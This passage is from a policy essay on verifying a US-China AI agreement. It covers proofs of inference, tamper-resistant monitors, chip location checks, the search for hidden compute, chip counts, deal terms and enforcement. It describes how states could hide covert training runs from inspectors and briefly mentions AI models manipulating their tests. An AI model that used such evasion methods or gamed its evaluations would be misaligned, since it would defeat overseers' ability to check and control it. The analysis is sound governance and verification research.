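Cryptography offers a way to avoid the trusted facility. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a model's answer. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the answer came from the model the company had committed to, without seeing the model's weights. The proof would be equally convincing no matter who made the chips. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

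The drawback is the extra computation, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference. No company could sustain that for every answer, but an inspector wouldn't need proof of every answer. If the company had to prove one answer in a thousand, chosen afterwards at random, the extra computation would be about 7% to 9.5% of its ordinary inference, which is a heavy but conceivable burden.

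FlashProve covers only inference, so it would suit a pause on training but not a cap. Checking that a training run stays within a limit is probably harder, but a cap would let useful training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference. There is also a political reason to avoid this, since neither the United States nor China currently wants a complete pause, and a tool that works only during one could go unused.

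Knowing which model ran also doesn't show whether it was safe to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says that measuring what frontier models can do is still a difficult problem. Beijing could have proof that an American company was running only the model that had passed its tests and still not know whether the tests were any good.

### Who builds the monitor

All these methods except pure mathematics rely on equipment, and each government will ask who made it. A Chinese-made sensor in an American data centre might be a listening device, and an American-made one might report that all was well regardless of what the chips were doing.

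Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began designing a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the shape of the warhead part inside. The instrument would show only a green or red light. The Russians needed to be sure that it recorded nothing else and the inspectors that green meant plutonium, but whoever had last been alone with the instrument could have altered it. The project ended in 2002 with working demonstrations, but inspectors never used the method on a real stockpile.

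One solution is to make many copies of a device and choose among them at random. Suppose an American company supplies ten identical sensors, and Chinese inspectors pick nine to take apart and one to install. If the company has rigged one sensor, it has a 10% chance of getting it installed and a 90% chance of being caught. This works for a sensor that measures electric current, which is simple enough to understand completely, but it works much less well for an advanced chip with tens of billions of transistors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey from Oxford which found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. A software update cannot repair such tampering.

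Cankaya and colleagues designed their traffic recorder so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Light passing through glass splitters, which have no circuits to tamper with, would link the company's equipment to the inspectors'. Each side would get its own copy of the signal and check it on its own computer. The company could see everything the inspectors' computer sent back to them and confirm that it was only hashes. Both sides would help generate any random numbers the device needed, so neither could use them to hide a message.

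The expected cost of a demonstration is about that of a small engineering team for a few months, and the parts are comparatively cheap. The design is clever, but it works only if data has no other way to leave the building, so people would have to inspect the walls, cables and radio signals. Engineers have yet to test the complete device.

### The H20 and chip location checks

China has already alleged that an American chip, Nvidia's H20, contains a backdoor. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with American export rules so that it could sell it in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's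 technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, and its head of security published a statement opposing both backdoors and kill switches. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Beijing had a commercial motive for the accusation, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But American politicians had made the accusation easier to believe. In May 2025 Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after sale and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Chinese officials could reasonably describe the second measure as a remote off switch.

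The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced later that month, was milder. It would require makers of AI chips to equip their chips with location-verification technology before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft does not require kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

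A simple way to check a chip's location is for a server at a known place to send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the area down. The check shows roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is computing. Its main weakness is that the chip identifies itself with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

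*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 chips. But the industry has resisted it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia had described location checks by software as technically feasible. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

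In mid-November the bill was not yet law, and senators were considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill. As drafted, it would also accept weaker evidence of a chip's location, such as inspections or a company's own statement.

If the bill passes, engineers will gain experience with technology that an AI agreement could use, which is why Avellar and Grunewald recommend export controls as a testing ground. But Chinese companies would first encounter the technology as a tool for enforcing American sanctions against them. Beijing could much more easily accept a location check that the two countries had designed together and that also applied to chips in Virginia and Texas, even though the technology would be almost the same.

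### How soon the tools could be ready

Two years ago, Scher and Thiergart thought that most verification methods needed years of research, but they expected one, a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing AI chips, to take less than two years to design and test. Public work on such attachments is still at the stage of designs and pilots. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concluded in 2025 that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though no government has made an effort on that scale so far.

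The field is growing, though. In May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss sensors, recomputation and cryptographic proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Amodo reports that this team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. The team's independence matters because developers are rarely the best people to find weaknesses in their own devices.

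So far, neither government has much reason to believe the other's test results. They could follow the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Each team brought its own instruments. Two years later, the countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. They had signed it in 1974 but had not been able to verify compliance to Washington's satisfaction. An AI version could start with one rack of ordinary chips and an open model, so that neither side would expose any secrets, and let each country's engineers try to cheat the other's monitors.

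## Finding AI projects that were never declared

Monitors on chips and cables work only at sites that a government has declared. A government that wanted to break the agreement could follow the rules at those sites and run a banned project somewhere else. Suppose inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a violation at a declared data centre and a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would use the secret one, so inspectors would have only a 30% chance of detecting it.

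Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding undeclared compute as a separate task from checking declared compute. Koopmanschap and Barten say the search for undeclared compute is the task most likely to fail first. If dangerous models come to need less compute, inspectors can still watch each declared chip, but they will find it hard to tell small hidden sites from ordinary buildings.

### How big a hidden project would be

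Take a training run of 10²⁷ operations that must finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip is capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, the run needs

10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 400 megawatts. Smaller runs need proportionally less.

| Operations | Chips | Power | Same demand as | Could satellites find it at one site? |
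|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | 340,000 American homes | Very probably |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 34,000 homes | Probably, unless someone hides it well |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 3,400 homes | Probably not |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100 chips would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but need large cooling equipment, often including cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

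The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study looked at data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined effort might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

Thermal images can help identify data centers in buildings that look like warehouses, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A neighboring steelworks or water could mask that heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal images would reveal a submerged site only in very shallow or calm water. It considers an underwater project with 100,000 H100 chips technically feasible, but repairs would be extremely difficult. Data centers in old mines would be much easier to maintain, and the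 mine owners could pass off the construction as ordinary mining.

A government could also use fewer chips and run them for longer. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in two years if they ran constantly and used lower-precision arithmetic. They would draw 32 megawatts, which satellites could still detect. To disguise that much demand, the project would need to be at a site that already uses a lot of power, such as a refinery or steel mill, and Parshall estimates only about fifty American industrial sites are big enough.

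### Counting the world's chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because a training run needs chips even if a developer divides it among many buildings. Under the scheme in AI Frontiers, the leading chip producers would hand over production and sales records, and the two governments would compare these with the chips each had declared. They would then use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

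Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a company. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

That is more than three times the number needed for the 10²⁷ run in the table. Even a 1% error in the worldwide chip count could hide about 200,000 chips, enough to finish that run in under five months. Inspectors would also have to watch for working chips that a government had reported as broken, and could ask to see the broken ones.

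The Chinese figure of 1.12 million is probably the least certain of these numbers, partly because of smuggling. The American think tank CNAS (2025) cites a Chinese start-up founder's estimate that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024, although Washington had banned their export to the country. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. Nusca (2025) reports that American authorities have secretly tracked shipments of AI hardware to see whether they ended up in China.

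Legal American sales have recently added little to China's supply of AI chips. The United States relaxed its controls on some of these chips in late 2025, but Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted ones.

Estimates of China's production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Kessler had reason to say that export controls were working, and Bloomberg's figure was a plan that a shortage of memory chips or a low factory yield could disrupt. Huawei would need almost 18 months to make 290,000 chips at 200,000 a year, and about six months at 600,000 a year. A hidden project would need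 more than 290,000 Chinese chips because they are less powerful, as Chan noted in testimony to a House committee.

Neither estimate is precise enough for an agreement, and counting chips at the factories would work only if inspectors knew about every factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet make frontier chips in a secret factory, because it would be too large and complex to hide. But China is trying to build more of the necessary equipment itself. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’* relays a Reuters report that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, yet the public learned of it only after it was finished.

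### Following the electricity

The power grid offers a way to look for sites too small to spot in satellite images, because electricity that enters a line must come out somewhere. Parshall considers a site with only 16 H100s, which would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as about 20 homes. Most businesses use much less power after closing, so a constant load of that size on its own meter would stand out.

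Utilities already find hidden loads this small. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering its lines with the readings on customers' meters to locate the thefts, and eventually reduced them by more than 80%.

Chips behind a larger customer's meter are harder to spot. Parshall assumes that this customer, the host, must use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip site. A run of 10²⁶ operations lasting two years would need about 130 such sites. If inspectors visited 2,649 possible hosts a year at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site before the run ended. This is feasible, since the American workplace safety agency carries out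 about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

Hurrying would do little to help a cheat avoid detection. Finishing in three months instead of two years would take about eight times as many sites, so inspectors making the same number of visits a year would find one about eight times as quickly. Their chance of finding the project before it finished would be roughly the same.

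These estimates assume that meter data is accurate and that inspectors who visit the right building always find the chips. They also leave out sites with their own generators. The assumption about meters is reasonable for a government looking for a rogue company at home, but it fails if the United States is looking for a project run by the Chinese government, because China's state-owned grid companies could supply false readings. American inspectors would need their own meters at Chinese substations, and China might reasonably object to a rival mapping its electricity supply.

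### Suppliers, staff and spies

A large data centre also needs transformers, generators and cooling equipment, and unusual orders for these could point to a secret site. But the evidence is easy to misread. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes longer delivery times for Chinese-made transformers and generators as a sign that China was diverting them to its own projects, though a worldwide boom in data centres would cause the same delays.

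People can reveal information that equipment can't detect, such as the purpose of a project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. It cites a US financial regulator that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, or search a property with a warrant approved by an international judge.

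How well whistleblowing works depends mostly on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance of reporting a project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people would have a 63% chance of exposure that year, but one with 50 people would have only a 10% chance. A government would pick loyal staff and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. Using AI agents instead of engineers would also make a project harder to expose, because fewer people could report it.

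National intelligence agencies can look for projects without the other government's permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. Treaties since the 1970s have forbidden the superpowers to interfere with each other's national technical means, and an AI agreement could include the same rule. But intelligence can be hard to use as evidence, because an agency that learned of a site from a spy might be unable to prove the site exists without exposing the spy.

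Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only its chips and data centres are physically conspicuous. Much of the research needs few of them. He cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have created about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips. A small secret group could therefore improve training methods without doing a run that satellites or meters would detect, though it would need far more chips to test those methods on large models.

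### What makes hiding easier

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Parshall uses an estimate that training currently becomes about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, the 400-megawatt project would need less than 10 megawatts in under three and a half years. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 50% a year, that reduction would take about nine years. A limit on compute alone would become harder to enforce every year, even with perfect inspections.

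Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, each of which trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This wastes some of the compute, especially with many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that with sites of 16 chips, the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for a run of 10²⁶. Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator, assuming faster connections, and found that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need far fewer sites. Neither has tested a run of that size, so both results are extrapolations.

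Inspectors with access only to the United States and China would also miss models trained on rented computers in other countries. A Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia without moving any chips into China, and an American one could do the same in the Gulf. A company could also divide a training run among several cloud providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to splitting up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The agreement would have to cover data centres in other countries, or at least make cloud companies identify their largest customers and add up what each one used.

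### How likely and how fast

The most detailed public estimates of how well a country could hide a project come from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the two countries regulate AI together. It assumes that China competently diverts chips for a year before the deal begins and that the United States competently enforces its own policies. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could then keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. Before allowing for detection, the forecasters' median was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

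Even a hidden share of 1% could be a lot of compute, because the scenario is set in a world with many more chips than today. With 1.5 million H100s, a secret project could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than three weeks. The forecasters are not very worried about this because the declared projects would have far more compute. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports their estimate that a covert project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at under 10%.

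These are judgements based on a model, and the forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions. They are much more worried about covert projects if AI is already automating most AI research when the agreement starts. In predicting a long delay, they also assume that the declared projects keep growing and that those projects' best methods don't reach the secret one quickly. Under a complete pause, the declared projects would stop advancing, which would make it easier for the secret project to catch up.

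Even a 10% chance of success could be tempting. In the earlier example of a government that expected a decisive victory, winning was worth 30 points, so a 10% chance of winning is worth 3. If every failed project were exposed, the government would have to lose at least 3.3 points each time to be deterred. Returning to an open race would not be enough, since that was a loss of only 1 point in the example.

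How quickly governments could find an undeclared project depends on its size. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, well within even a four-month breakout time. Small sites could stay hidden for much longer. With 2,649 random visits a year, inspectors would have only a 31% chance of finding one of Parshall's 130 sites within three months. That delay might not matter if the sites were two years from finishing a model, but it would matter a great deal if they had started with a copy of an existing model and were using it for research.

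### What each side can learn about the other

Outsiders can learn more about American data centres than about Chinese ones. In early 2025 the public database of Epoch AI, a research group, covered about 43% of Meta's computing power but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Still, Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends checking company announcements against photographs, because announcements in either country can be wrong or out of date.

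A small error in the chip count is a greater risk for China than for the United States. Suppose American companies own 15 million chips. The United States could set up the 290,000-chip project by hiding about 2% of them, while China would have to hide about a quarter of its 1.12 million. If both governments accepted a 2% error, the United States could hide a project more than ten times as large as China could.

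The United States has better access to the sales records than China does, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and their main manufacturer is in Taiwan. It will learn less about China from those records as Chinese companies switch to Huawei's chips. A fair count would therefore require China to let Americans into the factories that make Huawei's chips, and the United States to show China which American companies had bought Nvidia's chips.

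## What each side would need from a deal, and how it would be enforced

Identical limits on both countries could keep the United States permanently ahead or end its lead, depending on what they limit, so the terms of a deal could be unfair even if the chip count is fair.

### A freeze or a common ceiling

In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is right and both countries stop training new models on the same day, American companies stay about six months ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. If the two governments instead cap training runs somewhat above today's largest, American companies reach the cap first and have to wait while Chinese companies catch up.

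A limit on research involves the same choice. Suppose American companies have six times as much compute as Chinese ones. If each country may use 20% of its compute to make models more capable, the United States keeps its sixfold advantage. If each may use the same absolute amount, the advantage disappears. The United States will prefer freezes and percentages, and China will prefer equal ceilings.

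Countries have sometimes accepted a lower limit than their rivals in return for something else. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. In exchange, the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The ratio held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers resented it, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

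An AI deal could set an end date for the inequality between the two countries. They might freeze training for a year, then move to a common ceiling on a date agreed in advance. China would know how long it would be second, and the United States would have to decide whether it could accept parity afterwards.

### Threatening to throttle China

In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched recent American reasoning models, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response. By October 2026, they also wanted the United States to be ready to throttle Chinese AI, most obviously by restricting chips, unless China joined a mutual deal, because they believed China would not accept permanent second place. Their subtitle describes the proposed swap as "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

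The threat of throttling is meant to make refusing a deal worse for China. Suppose China gets 1 point from an open race, 0.5 from a freeze that leaves it second, and 2 from equal limits. It would refuse the freeze, but if throttling reduced the value of racing to 0, it would accept either deal. China would also have to believe that the throttling will stop once it signs. Amodei wants to slow AI down while also keeping advanced chips out of China, which would leave Washington with nothing to offer in exchange.

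Chinese officials already suspect the United States of using safety to hold their country back, and pressure would seem to prove them right. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts how its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

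Pressure also encourages China to manage without American technology. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that export controls made Chinese AI development more costly and less certain, but that developers adapted. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. When Washington offered better chips in December 2025, China did not want them, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025).

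Those who favour pressure doubt that China would agree to much without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. A threat did open Chinese companies' audit files, but it came with a deadline and a clear demand. Washington has not publicly told China what it must do about AI safety to get the chip controls lifted. Until it does, Beijing has no reason to see the controls as an opening offer in a negotiation.

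How much Washington is willing to offer depends on how strong it thinks China is. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares the current fear to that of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right that the fear of China winning rests on a misreading of its capabilities, equal limits would be less risky for the United States than they look.

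### Chip controls after November

For most of 2026 Washington was easing pressure on China. Both countries had tightened trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration then held back new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how, in January, the administration replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China.

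A new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent therefore leads the AI dialogue with China while his department increases the pressure on China.

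A US interim final rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as American.

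On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much difference the next steps could make. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

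| | China expands chipmaking slowly | China expands it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| US lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers | 5 | 3 |
| US enforces strict controls and withdraws H200 licences | 17 | 5 |

If American compute were the same in every case, strict controls would reduce Chinese companies' compute by about 70% in the first column and 40% in the second. The threat of strict controls is therefore strongest while China still struggles to make its own chips, so an American negotiator would do better to use it soon.

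Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled middle course between the two policies, partly because Washington fears retaliation. It has reason to, since in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and missiles. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the new chip curbs could test the truce again.

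### What happens when one side cheats

The simplest penalty is suspension. If one country breaks a limit, the other may stop observing it. This requires no court, and international law already allows a country to suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach.

Whether this deters cheating depends on how long both sides expect the deal to last. Treat the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma as monthly scores. Mutual restraint earns each country 1 point a month more than an open race, and undetected cheating earns the cheater 4 more. Suppose the other side needs T months to discover the cheating, and the deal has a chance q of ending in any month for unrelated reasons. Honesty pays when

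(1 − q)ᵀ ≥ 3/4.

Inspectors have about 14 months to discover the cheating if q is 2%, but less than three months if q is 10%. They therefore need to discover it faster when the deal is less stable.

Complete suspension would also free both countries to do the dangerous work they had agreed to avoid. For a small violation, the agreement could instead allow the other country extra inspections or a matching training run. Russia tried partial suspension in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would still observe the limits, and the United States withheld its own data in response. Satellites could still count missile silos, but if inspectors left the data centres under an AI agreement, each country would lose most of its evidence about the other's training runs.

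Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on when to slow or stop AI development. Her warning signs include AI systems rapidly taking over AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual jumps in a company's compute. If safeguards could not keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before dangerous abilities emerged. She expects verification to be imperfect but to make cheating risky and costly enough to be a bad strategy.

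This should be easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit, since neither side gives anything up until a warning sign appears. But the country in the lead would normally reach the warning signs first. American companies would have to slow down while Chinese ones caught up, so Wagman's brakes would act much like a common ceiling. The two governments would also have to agree that a sign had appeared. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was so imprecise that they would have argued over whether it had reached a threshold of double speed.

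The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of doing business there. An AI body could similarly warn chip suppliers and cloud companies about a country that broke the rules. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, and an AI body would probably find it just as hard to list either one.

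The global body that OpenAI suggested in May would have the same difficulty. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, imagined the United States leading the body and China joining as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. Such a body could still establish facts that would be awkward to deny. But Beijing may prefer its own version. In July, the chair's statement at a Chinese AI conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

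One kind of enforcement requires no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seeks AI dominance. They might hack its training runs, disrupt its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it could deter both sides from seeking dominance.

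The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in some respects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government would have to judge from outside how close a rival's AI company was to a decisive advance, and could strike too early or too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2025 that deterrence would need clearer red lines. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, and it could start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a preventive war against a near-equal would probably be extremely damaging for the United States. The threat of sabotage is a poor substitute for inspectors, but it may make both governments more willing to accept them, because inspectors could show that there was nothing worth attacking.

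### A complete draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted a full agreement, article by article. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades, so it goes much further than a pacing agreement. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run it by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

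| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Existing models | No further training run above 10²³ operations |
| Existing chips | Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility |
| New chips | Monitoring from factory to data centre, and possibly a limit on yearly production |
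| Research | Bans or controls on work towards more capable general models, cheaper training or better AI chips |
| Suspected sites | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |

The draft's limit on training is very low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, with about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. With 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a declared facility, a developer would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also forbids linking several small clusters to get around this.

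Each country would update its list of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, which would make it harder to hide good chips by reporting them broken. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor how the declared chips were used. If this monitoring could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

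Under the draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance using their own intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust the technical body's conclusions. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received. This suits two governments that distrust each other, but it would also give each a fairly complete map of the other's AI data centres. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, but the other side's military planners might also use the map to choose targets.

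A serious flaw in the rule for challenge inspections is that either country could block an inspection on its own territory, because the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus and would start with only two members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement could also let inspections go ahead by default, perhaps within the same limit of 20 a year.

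The draft's penalties begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" AI development. This might work against a small country or a company acting alone. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, a council that needed that country's consent would not punish it, and the other country could only impose its own sanctions, withdraw, or sabotage the violator's AI development.

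### Which clauses politics would block

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Washington would probably reject the training ban first, because it would stop every American company from building new frontier models while the president thinks his country is winning. The draft's approval rule would also let a Chinese official at an American data centre refuse a training run. Michael Kratsios would be unlikely to accept that, since he objects even to dialogue that drifts towards global governance.

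Beijing would have different objections. The ban on designing better AI chips would keep Huawei behind Nvidia indefinitely. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, so Washington could block purchases China needs to catch up. American companies could also keep running their best existing models. A Chinese negotiator could read these clauses as keeping China behind permanently, even though Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan.

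Two other clauses involve issues that China already has grievances about. The draft suggests that chips might include a way for the Executive Council to disable them remotely, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. Inspectors would also need access to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. The draft would copy an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty. Beijing tolerates that arrangement, so access to Taiwan may be one of the easier problems to solve.

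The early steps are more realistic. The draft mentions an alternative in which countries would declare their largest data centres first (those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents) and smaller ones later. Satellites can already find the largest ones, so both governments would reveal little by declaring them.

Trump's public positions seem to rule out most of the draft but not all cooperation. In Shenzhen he spoke against global AI rules, yet he and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails", and he had approved the incident channel in September. If he mainly objects to an institution that could overrule him, these positions are compatible, and he might accept a deal between the two presidents that either could leave. A bilateral council with an American veto would be closer to such a deal than OpenAI's global body. But he would probably reject the draft's director-general, who could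 tighten limits for 30 days before the council voted. His refusal in October to work with China on AI safety is harder to explain this way.

### Could Washington deliver its companies?

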